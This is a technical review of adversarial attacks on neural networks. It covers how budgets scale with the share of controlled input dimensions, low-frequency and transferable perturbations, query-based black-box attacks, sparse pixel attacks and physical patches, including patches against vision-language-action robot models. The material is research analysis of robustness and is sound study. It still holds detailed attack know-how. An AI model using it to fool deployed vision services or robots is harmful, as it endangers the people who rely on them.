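| Share of dimensions controlled | ℓ∞ budget needed | ℓ2 budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 × | 1 × |
| 50% | 2 × | 1.4 × |
| 10% | 10 × | 3.2 × |
| 1% | 100 × | 10 × |
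| 0.1% | 1,000 × | 32 × |

For equal weights, the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 columns describe the same attack, although partial control increases the distortion much more under ℓ∞. With 1% of the coordinates, the attacker has to change each one 100 times as much to keep the sum the same. The ℓ∞ size, which is the largest single change, therefore grows by a factor of 100. The ℓ2 size grows by a factor of only √(1/100) × 100 = 10, because there are a hundredth as many changes to add up. Which column matters depends on what limits the attacker in practice. For example, the ℓ∞ column applies if a monitor checks each reading separately, and the ℓ2 column applies if it checks the total squared deviation of all the readings.

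The exchange rate also gives a shortcut for testing. Godfrey and colleagues consider an attacker who can reach 50 of 500 inputs, and propose extrapolating from an attack on all 500. A developer could run that attack with a tenth of the attacker's ℓ∞ budget and use its success rate to estimate the risk from a typical set of 50 inputs.

Godfrey and colleagues also report that success fell markedly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions. The law contains no such threshold. Under ℓ∞, losing 90% of the dimensions is equivalent to cutting the budget to a tenth. If a tenth of the budget is still enough to fool the network on nearly every image, the success rate barely falls. But when the full budget is only just enough, losing even half the dimensions should cause many attacks to fail. The 10% figure therefore reflects the budgets and networks in these experiments,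 and defenders can't rely on it as a safe level of exposure.

### Where the pixel range stops the trade

An attacker's budget is limited because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Suppose an attacker changes all 150,528 values of a photograph by 8/255 each, a common ℓ∞ budget in research on smaller images. The changes total 150,528 × 8/255, or about 4,720. If the score were linear, an attacker who controls random coordinates would need at least about 4,720 of them, or 3.1% of the total, to match that effect, even if each could move by the full range of 1.

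The true number is higher, because few pixels can move that far. A pixel with value x can rise by only 1 − x or fall by only x, and the gradient determines which way the attacker has to move it. If pixel values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the attacker could move each one by half the range on average, and would need about 9,440 coordinates.

Under a linear score, an attacker who controls 1% of the coordinates would have to move each by 100 × 8/255, more than three times the whole range, to match full control with a budget of 8/255. Moving each coordinate across the whole range would achieve only as much as full control with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255. Coordinates that start partway through the range have less room to move, which roughly halves that figure. The attacker may still succeed on images with small margins, but raising the budget beyond the whole range would not help.

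The same limit applies under ℓ2, though it takes effect at a smaller number of coordinates. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, and a common ℓ2 budget for them is 0.5. Spread evenly, that budget changes each value by about 0.009, for a total of about 28. An attacker therefore needs at least 28 coordinates, each changed by its full range, to match that total. For the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the minimum is 97 coordinates.

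Godfrey and colleagues' experiments already include this limit, because their attack returned every pixel to the valid range after each step. With very few coordinates, the attack worked poorly even at large budgets. The law is therefore best read as a trade-off between dimensions and distortion that holds only until the controlled pixels reach the ends of their valid range.

### The exception for ℓ1 budgets

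For an ℓ1 budget, the factor (k/n)^(1/q) equals 1, so the formula implies that an attacker with fewer dimensions needs no more distortion, as in the earlier example with equal weights. But with unequal weights, the attacker does best by changing the coordinate with the steepest slope, and a random set of coordinates usually doesn't include it.

The extra distortion needed therefore depends on how much smaller the largest weight in the random set tends to be than the largest weight overall. Godfrey and colleagues estimated this by assuming normally distributed weights. For a 784-dimensional digit, their formula implies that an attacker with 10% of the coordinates needs about 1.3 times as much distortion as one with all of them, and an attacker with 1% needs about 2.1 times as much. Both figures are far lower than the corresponding ones for ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

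In the experiment on digits, the curves for 10% of the coordinates or more were close together without rescaling, as the simple formula predicts, but the curves for the smallest values of k were farther apart. The normal estimate accounted fairly well for the curves at the smallest k but overcorrected for somewhat larger sets. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, attack success fell at the highest budgets. A larger budget cannot make an ideal attack worse, so Godfrey and colleagues suspected that their search method was at fault.

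Earlier work gives grounds for that suspicion. Croce and Hein (2021) showed in *Mind the Box* that standard ℓ1 attacks left part of their budget unused because they first brought the change within the budget and then clipped pixel values to the valid range. This procedure also put some permitted changes out of reach. Projecting onto both limits at once made the attacks stronger.

They also showed that the pixel range forces an ℓ1 attacker to change several coordinates. A single pixel can change by at most 1, whereas a common ℓ1 budget for CIFAR-10 is 12. For pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best step on a linear score with budget ε changes more than 2ε coordinates on average, over a realistic range of budgets. A CIFAR-10 attacker with a budget of 12 would therefore change at least about 24 coordinates, and one who controls fewer would usually have budget left over.

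Godfrey and colleagues tried the opposite extreme, an attack that changes only the steepest coordinate at each step. It did about as well as their main ℓ1 attack at small budgets but did poorly at large ones and failed on ImageNet. With 16 steps, it could change at most 16 coordinates. Croce and Hein avoided this problem by starting with a fifth of all coordinates and narrowing the selection as the search went on. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on k with this stronger attack, so how much more ℓ1 distortion an attacker with fewer dimensions needs remains poorly measured.

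### Later evidence and untested cases

The law describes averages over random subspaces, and particular subspaces can depart from it in either direction. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, studied why black-box attacks succeed with so few queries, even though having few queries in effect confines them to a small subspace. At the other extreme, *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) describes subspaces in which no change, however large, affects the output. If a network's first layer combines 784 inputs into 500 sums, at least 284 independent directions leave every sum unchanged. An attacker confined to those directions cannot change the output, although the law predicts success with 1.7 times the usual ℓ2 budget.

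*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) makes the same contrast within one experiment. It uses a network's trained parameters to compute the subspace in which adversarial changes should lie. Removing the changes' component in that subspace reduced attack success from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing their component in a random subspace of the same dimension reduced it only to 25.42%. The small drop from the random removal fits the law qualitatively, but it is a weak test because the experiment only trimmed existing changes. An attacker who searched for new changes in the remaining dimensions might have done better.

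*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) discusses a 2023 theoretical result by Melamed and colleagues for data that occupy only part of the input space. If the data leave g of the n dimensions unused, a two-layer ReLU network whose weights stay close to their random starting values has an adversarial change within those g dimensions. The ℓ2 length of this change is at most on the order of √(n/g) times the network's output. This is the formula of Fawzi and colleagues with g in place of k, although here the data determine the subspace.

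The dimension k is easy to confuse with the one estimated in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, which is the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For ResNet-50, that dimension is over 130,000 of the 150,528 available, compared with about 20 for natural images of a class. In a simplified model of CIFAR-10, enlarging such a set from a few dimensions to all 3,072 reduced the average squared distance to it from about 500 to about 50. This could help explain why boundaries are so close to begin with, whereas the exchange rate describes how much further away they are for an attacker who controls only some dimensions.

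The experiments of Godfrey and colleagues also don't show whether larger inputs are more vulnerable. They tested how success depends on k within each network, where n was fixed, so dividing k by n only rescaled the axis. Both Godfrey and colleagues and Fawzi and colleagues used only image classifiers with ordinary training. Paiton and colleagues found that training on adversarial examples makes boundaries flatter, which should help the law to hold for networks trained that way.

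## How much does it matter which dimensions the attacker controls?

The trade-off between the number of dimensions and the budget holds for a random set of dimensions. Godfrey and colleagues point out that in most attacks restricted to a subspace, the attacker chooses the subspace more carefully. Depending on that choice, a hundred dimensions can be useless to the attacker or as useful as several thousand random ones.

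### Equal numbers of dimensions with unequal effects

Suppose a linear score has 10,000 inputs. A hundred of the weights have size 0.1 and the other 9,900 have size 0.01. The table shows how far an attacker can move the score.

| Coordinates controlled | ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 | ℓ2 budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 1.09 | 1.41 |
| The 100 with the largest weights | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 100 at random, on average | 0.011 | 0.14 |
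| 100 with small weights only | 0.010 | 0.10 |

An attacker who controls the 1% of coordinates with the largest weights keeps 71% of the ℓ2 effect of full control, compared with 10% for a random 1%. Matching the effect of controlling the 100 largest weights takes about 920 random coordinates under ℓ∞ and about 5,000 under ℓ2. The choice of coordinates matters more under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞ because the attacker can concentrate a shared budget on the large weights. Under ℓ1, the attacker needs only one large weight, and about 64% of random sets of 100 coordinates contain one.

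Under an ℓ2 budget, how useful a subspace is to the attacker depends on its alignment, α, the fraction of the gradient's length that remains after projection onto the subspace. To change a linear score by a given amount, the attacker needs 1/α times as much distortion as with full control. A random k-dimensional subspace has an alignment of about √(k/n), while the subspace of the 100 inputs with the largest weights has an alignment of 0.71. The gradient direction alone has an alignment of 1, so controlling it is as good as controlling all n dimensions. If the subspace is orthogonal to the gradient, α is 0 and the attacker can't change the score with any budget.

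An attacker with access to the model can compute the gradient at any one input and follow it. It is harder to find a small subspace, fixed in advance, that aligns with the gradients at many inputs.

### When a small subspace works on many inputs

Dohmatob and colleagues studied this problem for binary classifiers. They define the fooling rate of a subspace as the share of inputs the model assigns to one class that an ideal attacker can move to the other by adding a change that lies in the subspace and has ℓ2 norm at most ε. The rate counts only decisions that the attacker changes, so it is zero when ε is zero.

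On a linear score, the attack succeeds if the input's distance to the boundary is at most αε. For a curved score, they estimate the distance as the margin divided by the length of the gradient, and prove that

fooling rate ≥ (share of inputs with an estimated distance of at most α′ε) − δ − γ.

Here δ is the share of inputs where the subspace's alignment falls below α, γ is the share where the gradient is shorter than some minimum length β, and α′ is a reduced version of α that allows for curvature. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, α′ is α/2. The argument has three steps:

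1. The attacker moves along the gradient's projection onto the subspace. The score starts to fall at a rate of α times the gradient's length.
2. Curvature can slow the fall. After a distance s, it has cost the attacker at most Ls²/2.
3. If the score starts low enough, it still reaches zero within twice the distance that a linear score would require.

This version holds for budgets up to αβ/L. Another version suits ReLU networks, whose gradients jump. It assumes that the gradient changes by at most θ anywhere the attacker can reach, which gives α′ = α − θ/β. Dohmatob and colleagues show that networks with random weights meet these conditions, as do two-layer networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. They could not prove that fully trained networks do.

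An attack can succeed even within a small random subspace. Suppose inputs have 10,000 dimensions, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the decision boundary is linear and passes through the origin. A typical input has a length of about 100. An attacker who controls 100 random directions has an alignment of about 0.1 with the boundary's normal, so a change of length 10 can move an input across the boundary if it lies within a distance of 1, as about 68% of inputs do. With an alignment of 0.71, a change of length 1.4 would be enough for the same inputs.

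If the gradients at different inputs point in similar directions, an attacker can do much better with a well-chosen small subspace than with a random one. To choose the subspace, the attacker collects the unit gradients at many inputs and picks the k directions that together capture the largest share, s, of their squared length. If the gradients are spread evenly over all directions, s is k/n. But if s is 0.9, the theorem of Dohmatob and colleagues guarantees an alignment of at least 0.5 on at least 87% of inputs. When the score is linear, the attacker needs at most twice as much distortion on those inputs as with control of all n dimensions, however large n is.

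When k is 1, the attacker has a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools the model on many inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported such patterns in 2017, and Dohmatob and colleagues attribute them to gradient directions shared across inputs. Dohmatob's group computed gradients at 1,000 inputs for several small networks, including a LeNet trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 8s. In each network, one direction accounted for a much larger share of the gradients than any other. When they added a perturbation in that direction to separate test inputs, the fooling rate rose quickly with the perturbation budget.

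They also ran PGD within random subspaces of several sizes. The fooling rates stayed above the predicted minimum in every case, including for an adversarially trained LeNet and a residual network on CIFAR-10. This shows that the linear formula did not overstate how easily these networks can be fooled. But they computed the predictions with the curvature term set to zero, so the experiments do not test the theorem's curvature conditions.

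In an earlier version of the paper, Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the inputs in one class are spread evenly through a bounded region. Under this assumption, a single random pattern, chosen without any knowledge of the model, moves nearly all of them out of the region. The pattern's length is on the order of 1/√n of a typical input's, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. Real images clearly aren't spread this way, since much larger random noise often fails to change the label of a handwritten digit.

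### Smooth patterns in images

For images, broad, low-frequency waves are a good choice of subspace. Most of a photograph's recognisable content is in its low frequencies, which JPEG compression relies on, and Guo and colleagues reasoned that networks must respond strongly to those frequencies to recognise objects. They tested this on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, using Carlini and Wagner's attack, which follows the gradient to search for a short successful change, and restricting it to the lowest frequencies. The distortion column below converts their mean squared changes into ℓ2 lengths relative to full control, and the last column gives the prediction for a random subspace of the same size.

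| Dimensions (k) | Attack success | Distortion | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 100% | 1 × | 1 × |
| 2,352 | 100% | 1.6 × | 8 × |
| 588 | 95.5% | 2.4 × | 16 × |
| 147 | 56.0% | 2.4 × | 32 × |

The last two distortions are nearly equal, probably because with 147 dimensions the attack succeeded only on the easier images. If the score were linear, a factor of 1.6 would mean that the 2,352 smoothest patterns had an alignment of 0.63. They would account for 40% of the gradient's squared length but only 1.6% of the dimensions.

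Random noise gave similar results. Noise restricted to low frequencies changed the label more often than noise of the same length spread over all frequencies. The success rate peaked at about 2,352 dimensions and was lowest with all 150,528.

These results leave open whether smooth patterns work because they are smooth or because the attack has fewer dimensions to search. To separate the two explanations, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, held k fixed and built attacks on ImageNet models from low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. Low frequencies always worked best, so the number of dimensions alone can't explain their advantage.

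Restricting an attack to low frequencies helped only in some cases. Against a model with ordinary training, the unrestricted attack was stronger when it had access to the gradient. Against an adversarially trained model, the restriction helped when the search took only one step or had to reach a particular label, but not in an untargeted search of ten steps. An unrestricted attacker can also make every low-frequency change, so when the restricted attack does better, the unrestricted search must have missed a better change that was available to it.

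The largest gains came against four leading defences from a 2017 competition, each of which processed the image before passing it to an adversarially trained model. Sharma and colleagues computed the attacks on the model alone, then tested them with the processing in place. Low-frequency attacks succeeded much more often than unrestricted ones, and against the winning defence they succeeded as often as they would have without it. When an attack is computed on one model and used against another, extra dimensions can be a disadvantage, because the attack may rely on fine detail that the target discards.

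These findings have two limits. At the ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 used in most of the tests, people could see the smooth changes but not the unrestricted ones, so attacks with the same budget were not equally stealthy. The advantage of smooth changes also disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose 32×32-pixel images contain too narrow a range of frequencies.

### Directions that fool more than one model

An attack computed on a substitute model works on the target if the two models share sensitive directions. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured how many of these directions the models share.

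One method counts the perpendicular directions that each change the label within an ℓ2 budget ε. On a linear score, a direction works if its cosine with the gradient is at least r/ε, where r is the distance to the boundary. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than 1, so at most (ε/r)² directions can work. An attacker whose budget is five times the distance to the boundary therefore has at most 25 such directions. The count grows with the square of the budget, so it is not a fixed property of a network.

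Tramèr and colleagues used a budget of 5 on handwritten digits, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.18. The table gives average results for two pairs of networks. The last two rows show how often random changes from the space spanned by the directions fooled each network.

| | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that fool the first network | 44.3 | 15.2 |
| Of these, directions that also fool the second | 24.9 | 2.2 |
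| Random mixture fools the first network | 99% | 80% |
| Random mixture fools the second network | 89% | 63% |

For the fully connected pair, an attacker who controlled only about 25 of the 784 dimensions (3%), chosen using a substitute network, could thus still have a range of attacks on a network they had never queried. The convolutional pair shared far fewer dimensions, so the figure of 25 can't be assumed to hold for other designs.

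The two models' boundaries were also close together. In the attack direction, the substitute's boundary was on average 1.64 from a digit, and the target's boundary was another 0.32 away. With an adversarially trained target, the gap between the boundaries rose to 0.63, still easily within a budget of 5. An attacker can therefore compensate for imperfect knowledge of the target by moving somewhat past the substitute's boundary.

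*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) compared the gradients of substitute and target models. When the gradients aligned better, the changes that worked best against each model were more similar. For an attack to transfer, the target's gradient also has to be large enough for the change to matter. Models do not always share adversarial directions. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a version of the digits on which attacks did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, though neither was robust.

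### Why an attacker without gradients may use fewer dimensions

A black-box attacker faces a trade-off, because more dimensions reduce the distortion needed but take more queries.

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) proposed SimBA, a method that makes this trade-off easy to see. SimBA picks one colour value of one pixel at random and raises it by 0.2. If the model's confidence in the correct class falls, SimBA keeps the change. Otherwise it tries lowering the value by 0.2, and if that also fails, it leaves the value alone. It never picks the same colour value twice. After T successful steps, the total change has an ℓ2 length of 0.2 × √T.

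The earlier linear score has 10,000 weights of size 0.01 and a margin of 1, so an attacker with full control and full knowledge needs an ℓ2 change of 1. SimBA lowers the score by 0.002 at each step, so it needs 500 steps, or about 750 queries, since half of its first guesses have the wrong sign. The resulting change has an ℓ2 length of 4.5. Halving the step size to 0.1 would double the number of steps to 1,000 and reduce the length to 3.2. In general, after T steps the length is √(n/T) times the full-control distance, which is the random-subspace law with T in place of k. Halving the length therefore requires altering four times as many coordinates and making about four times as many queries.

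On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, SimBA fooled ResNet-50 98.6% of the time, using an average of 1,665 queries. Dohmatob and colleagues mistakenly cite 1,665 as the number of dimensions SimBA changes. The actual number is smaller, because changing each dimension takes at least one query. The changes had an average Euclidean length of 3.98, which at 0.2 per step implies that SimBA changed an average of at least about 400 dimensions per image. That puts the average share of dimensions changed between 0.3% and 1.1% of the 150,528 available.

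Guo, Gardner and colleagues also ran SimBA with low-frequency waves in place of pixels. Of the waves they sampled, 98% lowered the model's confidence when added or subtracted, compared with 73% of the single colour values. The median number of queries fell from 944 to 582, and the average length of the change to the image fell from 3.98 to 3.06. But when the attack had to produce a particular label, the low-frequency version failed on about 2.5% of images even after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on all of them. The smaller subspace did not contain a workable change for every image.

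These lengths cast some doubt on the factor of 1.6 for smooth patterns. If SimBA needed a change of 3.98 with about 1% of the coordinates or fewer, the random-subspace law implies a full-control distance of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. The full-control attack in the frequency experiment used about 2.0 on the same type of network, so it probably went well past the boundary. By the linear formula, SimBA's smooth steps were only about 1.7 times as effective as its pixel steps, whereas an alignment of 0.63 would imply about five times. In all this evidence, smooth patterns work better than random ones, but their advantage is probably smaller than the frequency experiment suggests.

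The cost of queries decides whether such attacks are practical. In 2019, Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 images for its Cloud Vision labelling service. SimBA removed the top three labels from about 70% of 50 test images, using at most 5,000 queries ($7.50) per image. Attacks from 2025 still reduce the number of dimensions they search. *GSBA$^K$* draws its trial changes from low frequencies because they retain much of the information in the gradient. *DP-TRAE* groups neighbouring pixels into blocks and changes each block together, since testing pixels one at a time takes too many queries.

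### Directions in which the data do not vary

Real inputs fill only a small part of their input space. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song estimated the intrinsic dimension of two image sets, which is the number of directions in which the images vary locally. Three methods gave estimates of 13 to 38 for handwritten digits, which have 784 input dimensions, and 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. The estimates for each set differ by a factor of about three, but all are far below the number of input dimensions.

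Training does little to constrain a model's behavior in directions where the training inputs don't vary. If every training input has x₂ = 0, the scores 4x₁ and 4x₁ + 50x₂ fit the data equally well, but an attacker who controls x₂ can change the second score a lot with a small change to x₂.

There are two accounts of how trained networks come to respond to such directions. Melamed and colleagues assume that the data lie exactly in a flat subspace. Each training step adds a mixture of training inputs to the first layer's weights, and this mixture has no component outside the subspace. The weights' components outside the subspace therefore keep their initial random values, which an attacker can use.

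Haldar and colleagues object that this weakness depends on stopping training early. If training continues until it converges, the useful weights grow until the leftover random ones are negligible in comparison. In their own model, the data form several clusters, each shifted slightly in a random direction across the whole input space. The shift carries no information about an input's content, but it is the same for every member of a cluster. The network therefore learns to use it as a clue to the label, which an attacker can then forge.

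In a model where the data doesn't vary in some input directions, a trained two-layer ReLU network provably labels typical new inputs correctly but has adversarial changes in those unused directions. As the gap between the input dimension and the intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which the data varies) grows, the ℓ2 size of these changes falls and then levels off, while their ℓ∞ size approaches zero. The ℓ∞ size can keep shrinking after the ℓ2 size levels off because spreading a change of fixed ℓ2 length over more coordinates changes each coordinate less.

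The proof assumes that the cluster centres are nearly at right angles, the noise is small and training has converged. It gives only upper limits on the size of the smallest successful change, so it does not show that a model with a small gap is safe. In ℓ2, the limit for changes within the data's own directions is about the same as the limit for unused directions, or slightly smaller, so the argument that unused directions are a special weakness depends mainly on ℓ∞.

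Haldar and colleagues tested the theory in several ways:

- On simulated data with an intrinsic dimension of 100, they increased the input dimension. The ℓ2 budget needed to cut accuracy to 10% followed the predicted trend, and a growing part of the unrestricted attack lay in the unused directions. Smaller starting weights helped only slightly, which counts against leftover random weights as the main cause, at least for data generated from their own model.
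- They added grey borders to handwritten digits, which raised the input dimension without adding information. A border three pixels wide raises it from 784 to 1,156. Wider borders made the networks easier to fool under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and the ℓ2 effect levelled off as predicted. Clothing images from the Fashion-MNIST set gave the same pattern under ℓ∞.
- They trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. The estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed, but the networks were more vulnerable at higher resolution under ℓ∞.

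In all these tests the attacker controlled every input, so k rose together with n. For an ℓ∞ attacker, a larger k alone increases the possible effect. The ℓ2 results on padded digits are more informative, since extra pixels help an ℓ2 attacker only if the network responds to them. But the grey padding may have contributed to those results, because a constant nonzero input acts like an extra bias term, which can lead the network to learn weights on the border. A test that used black borders, or one that prevented the attacker from changing the border, would separate these effects.

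The number of dimensions can reconcile the theory of unused directions with the success of smooth patterns, which lie where photographs vary most. Noise over all frequencies falls mostly in directions that real images hardly use, and it fools networks less often than smooth noise, so a typical unused direction must have a weak effect on its own. But there are so many unused directions that together they can still hold a large part of the gradient. An attacker who controls few dimensions would then do better with directions in which the data vary, while one who controls nearly the whole input can also exploit the unused ones.

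## How few coordinates are enough to change a decision?

A sparse attack changes at most k coordinates, whereas attacks that use smooth patterns or gradient directions change many coordinates slightly. The attacker can set each of the k coordinates to any permitted value and can choose different ones for every input. To find the best set for a linear score, the attacker multiplies each weight by the distance to the harmful end of that coordinate's range and changes the k coordinates with the largest products. In a deep network, the effect of one change depends on the others, so the attacker would have to compare whole sets. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 10¹⁷⁰ possible sets of 50 pixels, so attackers in practice look for a good set instead of the best one. Measured values of k are therefore upper limits on the number of coordinates an ideal attacker would need, and only a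 certificate can give a lower limit.

Some studies limit the number of altered pixels and others the number of altered colour values, so their results are not directly comparable.

### From saliency maps to random search

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced the saliency-map attack in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). The attack uses gradients to rank the input coordinates by how much changing them would help the attacker, changes the top-ranked ones, and then ranks the coordinates again.

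Two years later, Su and colleagues reduced the limit to a single pixel. Their attack changed the label of 68.36% of images in Kaggle's version of the CIFAR-10 test set. On the original test set, the rates for three networks were lower, at 22.6% to 35.2%, according to *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023). The attack changed AlexNet's label for 16.04% of ImageNet images, and the network's average confidence in the wrong label was only 23%. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) later counted only images that the network had labelled correctly before the attack. According to the same paper, a network can be vulnerable to one-pixel attacks but not to ordinary ones, or the reverse.

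Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) showed in *Sparse-RS* that an attacker without gradients could do better than existing attacks that used them. Sparse-RS starts with k random pixels and sets each of their colour values to 0 or 1 at random. At each step it swaps some of these pixels for others, coloured the same way, and keeps the swap only if the margin falls. It swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on.

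The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs that two ordinary networks got wrong after an attack on 50 pixels, or 0.1% of the image. The share includes photographs the networks got wrong before the attack.

| Attack | Access | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (adapted version) | gradients | 42.6% | 39.6% |
| PGD adapted to ℓ0 | gradients | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| Sparse-RS | scores only | 98.2% | 95.8% |

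With a limit of 50 single colour values, Sparse-RS still reached 92.8% and 88.8%. With 150 pixels it fooled VGG-16 on every photograph, and half of these attacks took 25 queries or fewer.

Gradients help so little here because they describe the effects of small changes, and a jump from black to white is large. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) stops searches partway and compares the predicted effect of adding each pixel with its true effect. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. So the linear formula works well for small changes spread over many pixels but predicts the effect of one large change poorly.

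Sparse-RS tests every swap of pixels on the model itself. Suppose that 50 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image are useful, and the attacker needs ten of them in a set of 20. If each useful pixel contributes equally, an attacker who swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only the swaps that help needs about 300 steps on average. An attacker who accepts every swap, without knowing which pixels are useful, succeeds at most about once in 70 million tries.

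The gradient is still useful for proposing swaps. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces an attack that uses the gradient to make some pixels more likely candidates and to set their colours, then uses the measured loss to decide whether to keep each swap. The paper compares this attack with the standard test, an ensemble of three attacks that includes Sparse-RS. In 17 of 18 settings, the single attack was stronger than the ensemble or within one percentage point of it.

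### How far robust training helps

In *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) searched for the smallest number of colour values they could change to alter a network's label for an image. A count of changed values can't guide a gradient search, because it jumps by one as soon as a value changes. They replaced it with the sum of δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + 0.001) over all coordinates, where δᵢ is the change to coordinate i. A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum and a change of 0.01 adds only 0.09, so the sum is close to a count but has a slope. The attack also resets the smallest changes to zero at every step, and does so more aggressively while the image fools the network.

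| Images and training | Wrong at k = 24 | Wrong at k = 50 | Median k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, trained against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks | 83.8% | 99.98% | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks | 76.5% | 95.4% | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1 attacks | 38.6% | 73.0% | 32 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 82.6% | 95.9% | 5 |
| ImageNet, trained against ℓ∞ attacks (first network) | 76.9% | 87.4% | 3 |
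| ImageNet, trained against ℓ∞ attacks (second network) | 50.7% | 65.1% | 23 |

Training against spread-out changes does not reliably protect a network against concentrated ones. The ℓ1 network on CIFAR-10 does better, as expected, because an ℓ1 budget favours changes to few coordinates. Cinà and colleagues assign k = 0 to any image the network already misclassifies, which lowers the median for networks that make many errors on unaltered images. This may be why the first robust ImageNet network has a lower median than the ordinary one.

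These counts may also be too high. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that σ-zero and the ℓ0 version of PGD left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many CIFAR-10 images correctly labelled as the standard ensemble did. That comparison limited the number of pixels changed, not the number of colour values. σ-zero also tries to make each change as small as possible rather than to succeed within a fixed k.

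*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) made it practical to train networks directly against sparse attacks, because its attack takes few enough steps to run during training. The attack splits the change into a mask, which selects the pixels to alter, and a set of new values. Gradient steps can't directly adjust a mask of zeros and ones, so the attack gives each pixel an importance score, updates the scores by gradient, and alters the k pixels with the highest scores.

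The resulting networks are much harder to fool, but testing them only with the attack used in training overstates the improvement. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) gives results for attacks that alter ten pixels in images from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. One network trained with Sparse-PGD labelled 67.0% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was at least 56.8% under Sparse-PGD but only 41.6% under Sparse-RS. An improved training method gave 63.8% on unaltered images and 55.3% under the full ensemble of attacks, so the ensemble overturned about 13% of the correct decisions.

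*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* finds the same gap on CIFAR-10. On networks trained against Sparse-PGD, that attack left 75–84% of images correctly labelled, while Sparse-RS left 35–61%. The correlation between a pixel's predicted and true effect was negative on these networks, so following the gradient tended to lead the attack to the wrong pixels. On ImageNet, Sparse-PGD can be the stronger attack. With 50 pixels and a robustly trained XCiT image transformer, it left 30.5% of photographs correctly labelled and Sparse-RS left 40.3%. Testing with a single attack can therefore badly overstate a network's resistance. Even this robust network gave wrong labels for about 70% of photographs when the attacker controlled 0.1% of the pixels.

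### Patches

An attacker who puts a sticker on an object controls a block of neighbouring pixels. They can choose the block's colours and position, but can't scatter the pixels. Croce and colleagues tested square patches on ImageNet photographs, using a new patch for each photograph.

| Patch and aim | Share of image | Access | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20, any wrong label | 0.8% | scores only | 87.8% | 79.5% |
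| 20 × 20, any wrong label | 0.8% | gradients | 98.3% | 82.2% |
| 40 × 40, one chosen label | 3.2% | scores only | 72.7% | 55.6% |
| 40 × 40, one chosen label | 3.2% | gradients | 99.4% | 94.8% |

When the attacker could see only the model's scores, a block of 400 pixels fooled VGG-16 less often than 50 scattered pixels did, so the freedom to scatter pixels helped more than having eight times as many. Croce and colleagues also made universal patches of 50 × 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, each designed to produce one chosen label on photographs it had not been fitted to. These patches succeeded about 71–73% of the time on VGG-16, even at random positions.

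Recent studies measure how patch size affects attacks on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the attacker had full access to one such model, OpenVLA. The attack success rate was modest for patches covering up to 1% of the image but jumped to 77% at 2% and 99% at 5%. Results varied most between runs at 2–3%, where the jump occurs.

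An attacker without access to the target model seems to need a larger patch. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) tested patches designed on one model against another. The second model still completed 79.75% of its tasks with a patch covering 3% of the image, 61.5% at 5%, 39% at 7% and 20.75% at 10%. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) likewise found that failures rose on every model tested as the patch grew from 2% to 10% of the view.

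An attacker can also fix the shape of the changed region in advance. *XSPA* (2026) restricts the changes to the two diagonals of an image, and reports that this was enough to disrupt labelling, captioning and question answering in models that combine images with text.

### Counting coordinates against classes

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, offered a reason why small sets of coordinates are enough. Suppose a model with two classes gives an input the scores 3 and 1, and an attacker wants the scores 1 and 3. Raising one coordinate by a adds a to the first score and 2a to the second. Raising another by b adds 2b to the first and b to the second. The attacker has to solve

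a + 2b = −2 and 2a + b = 2,

which gives a = 2 and b = −2. Each score adds one equation, and each adjustable coordinate adds one unknown. With m classes, m coordinates are therefore normally enough to produce any set of scores, however many other inputs the model has.

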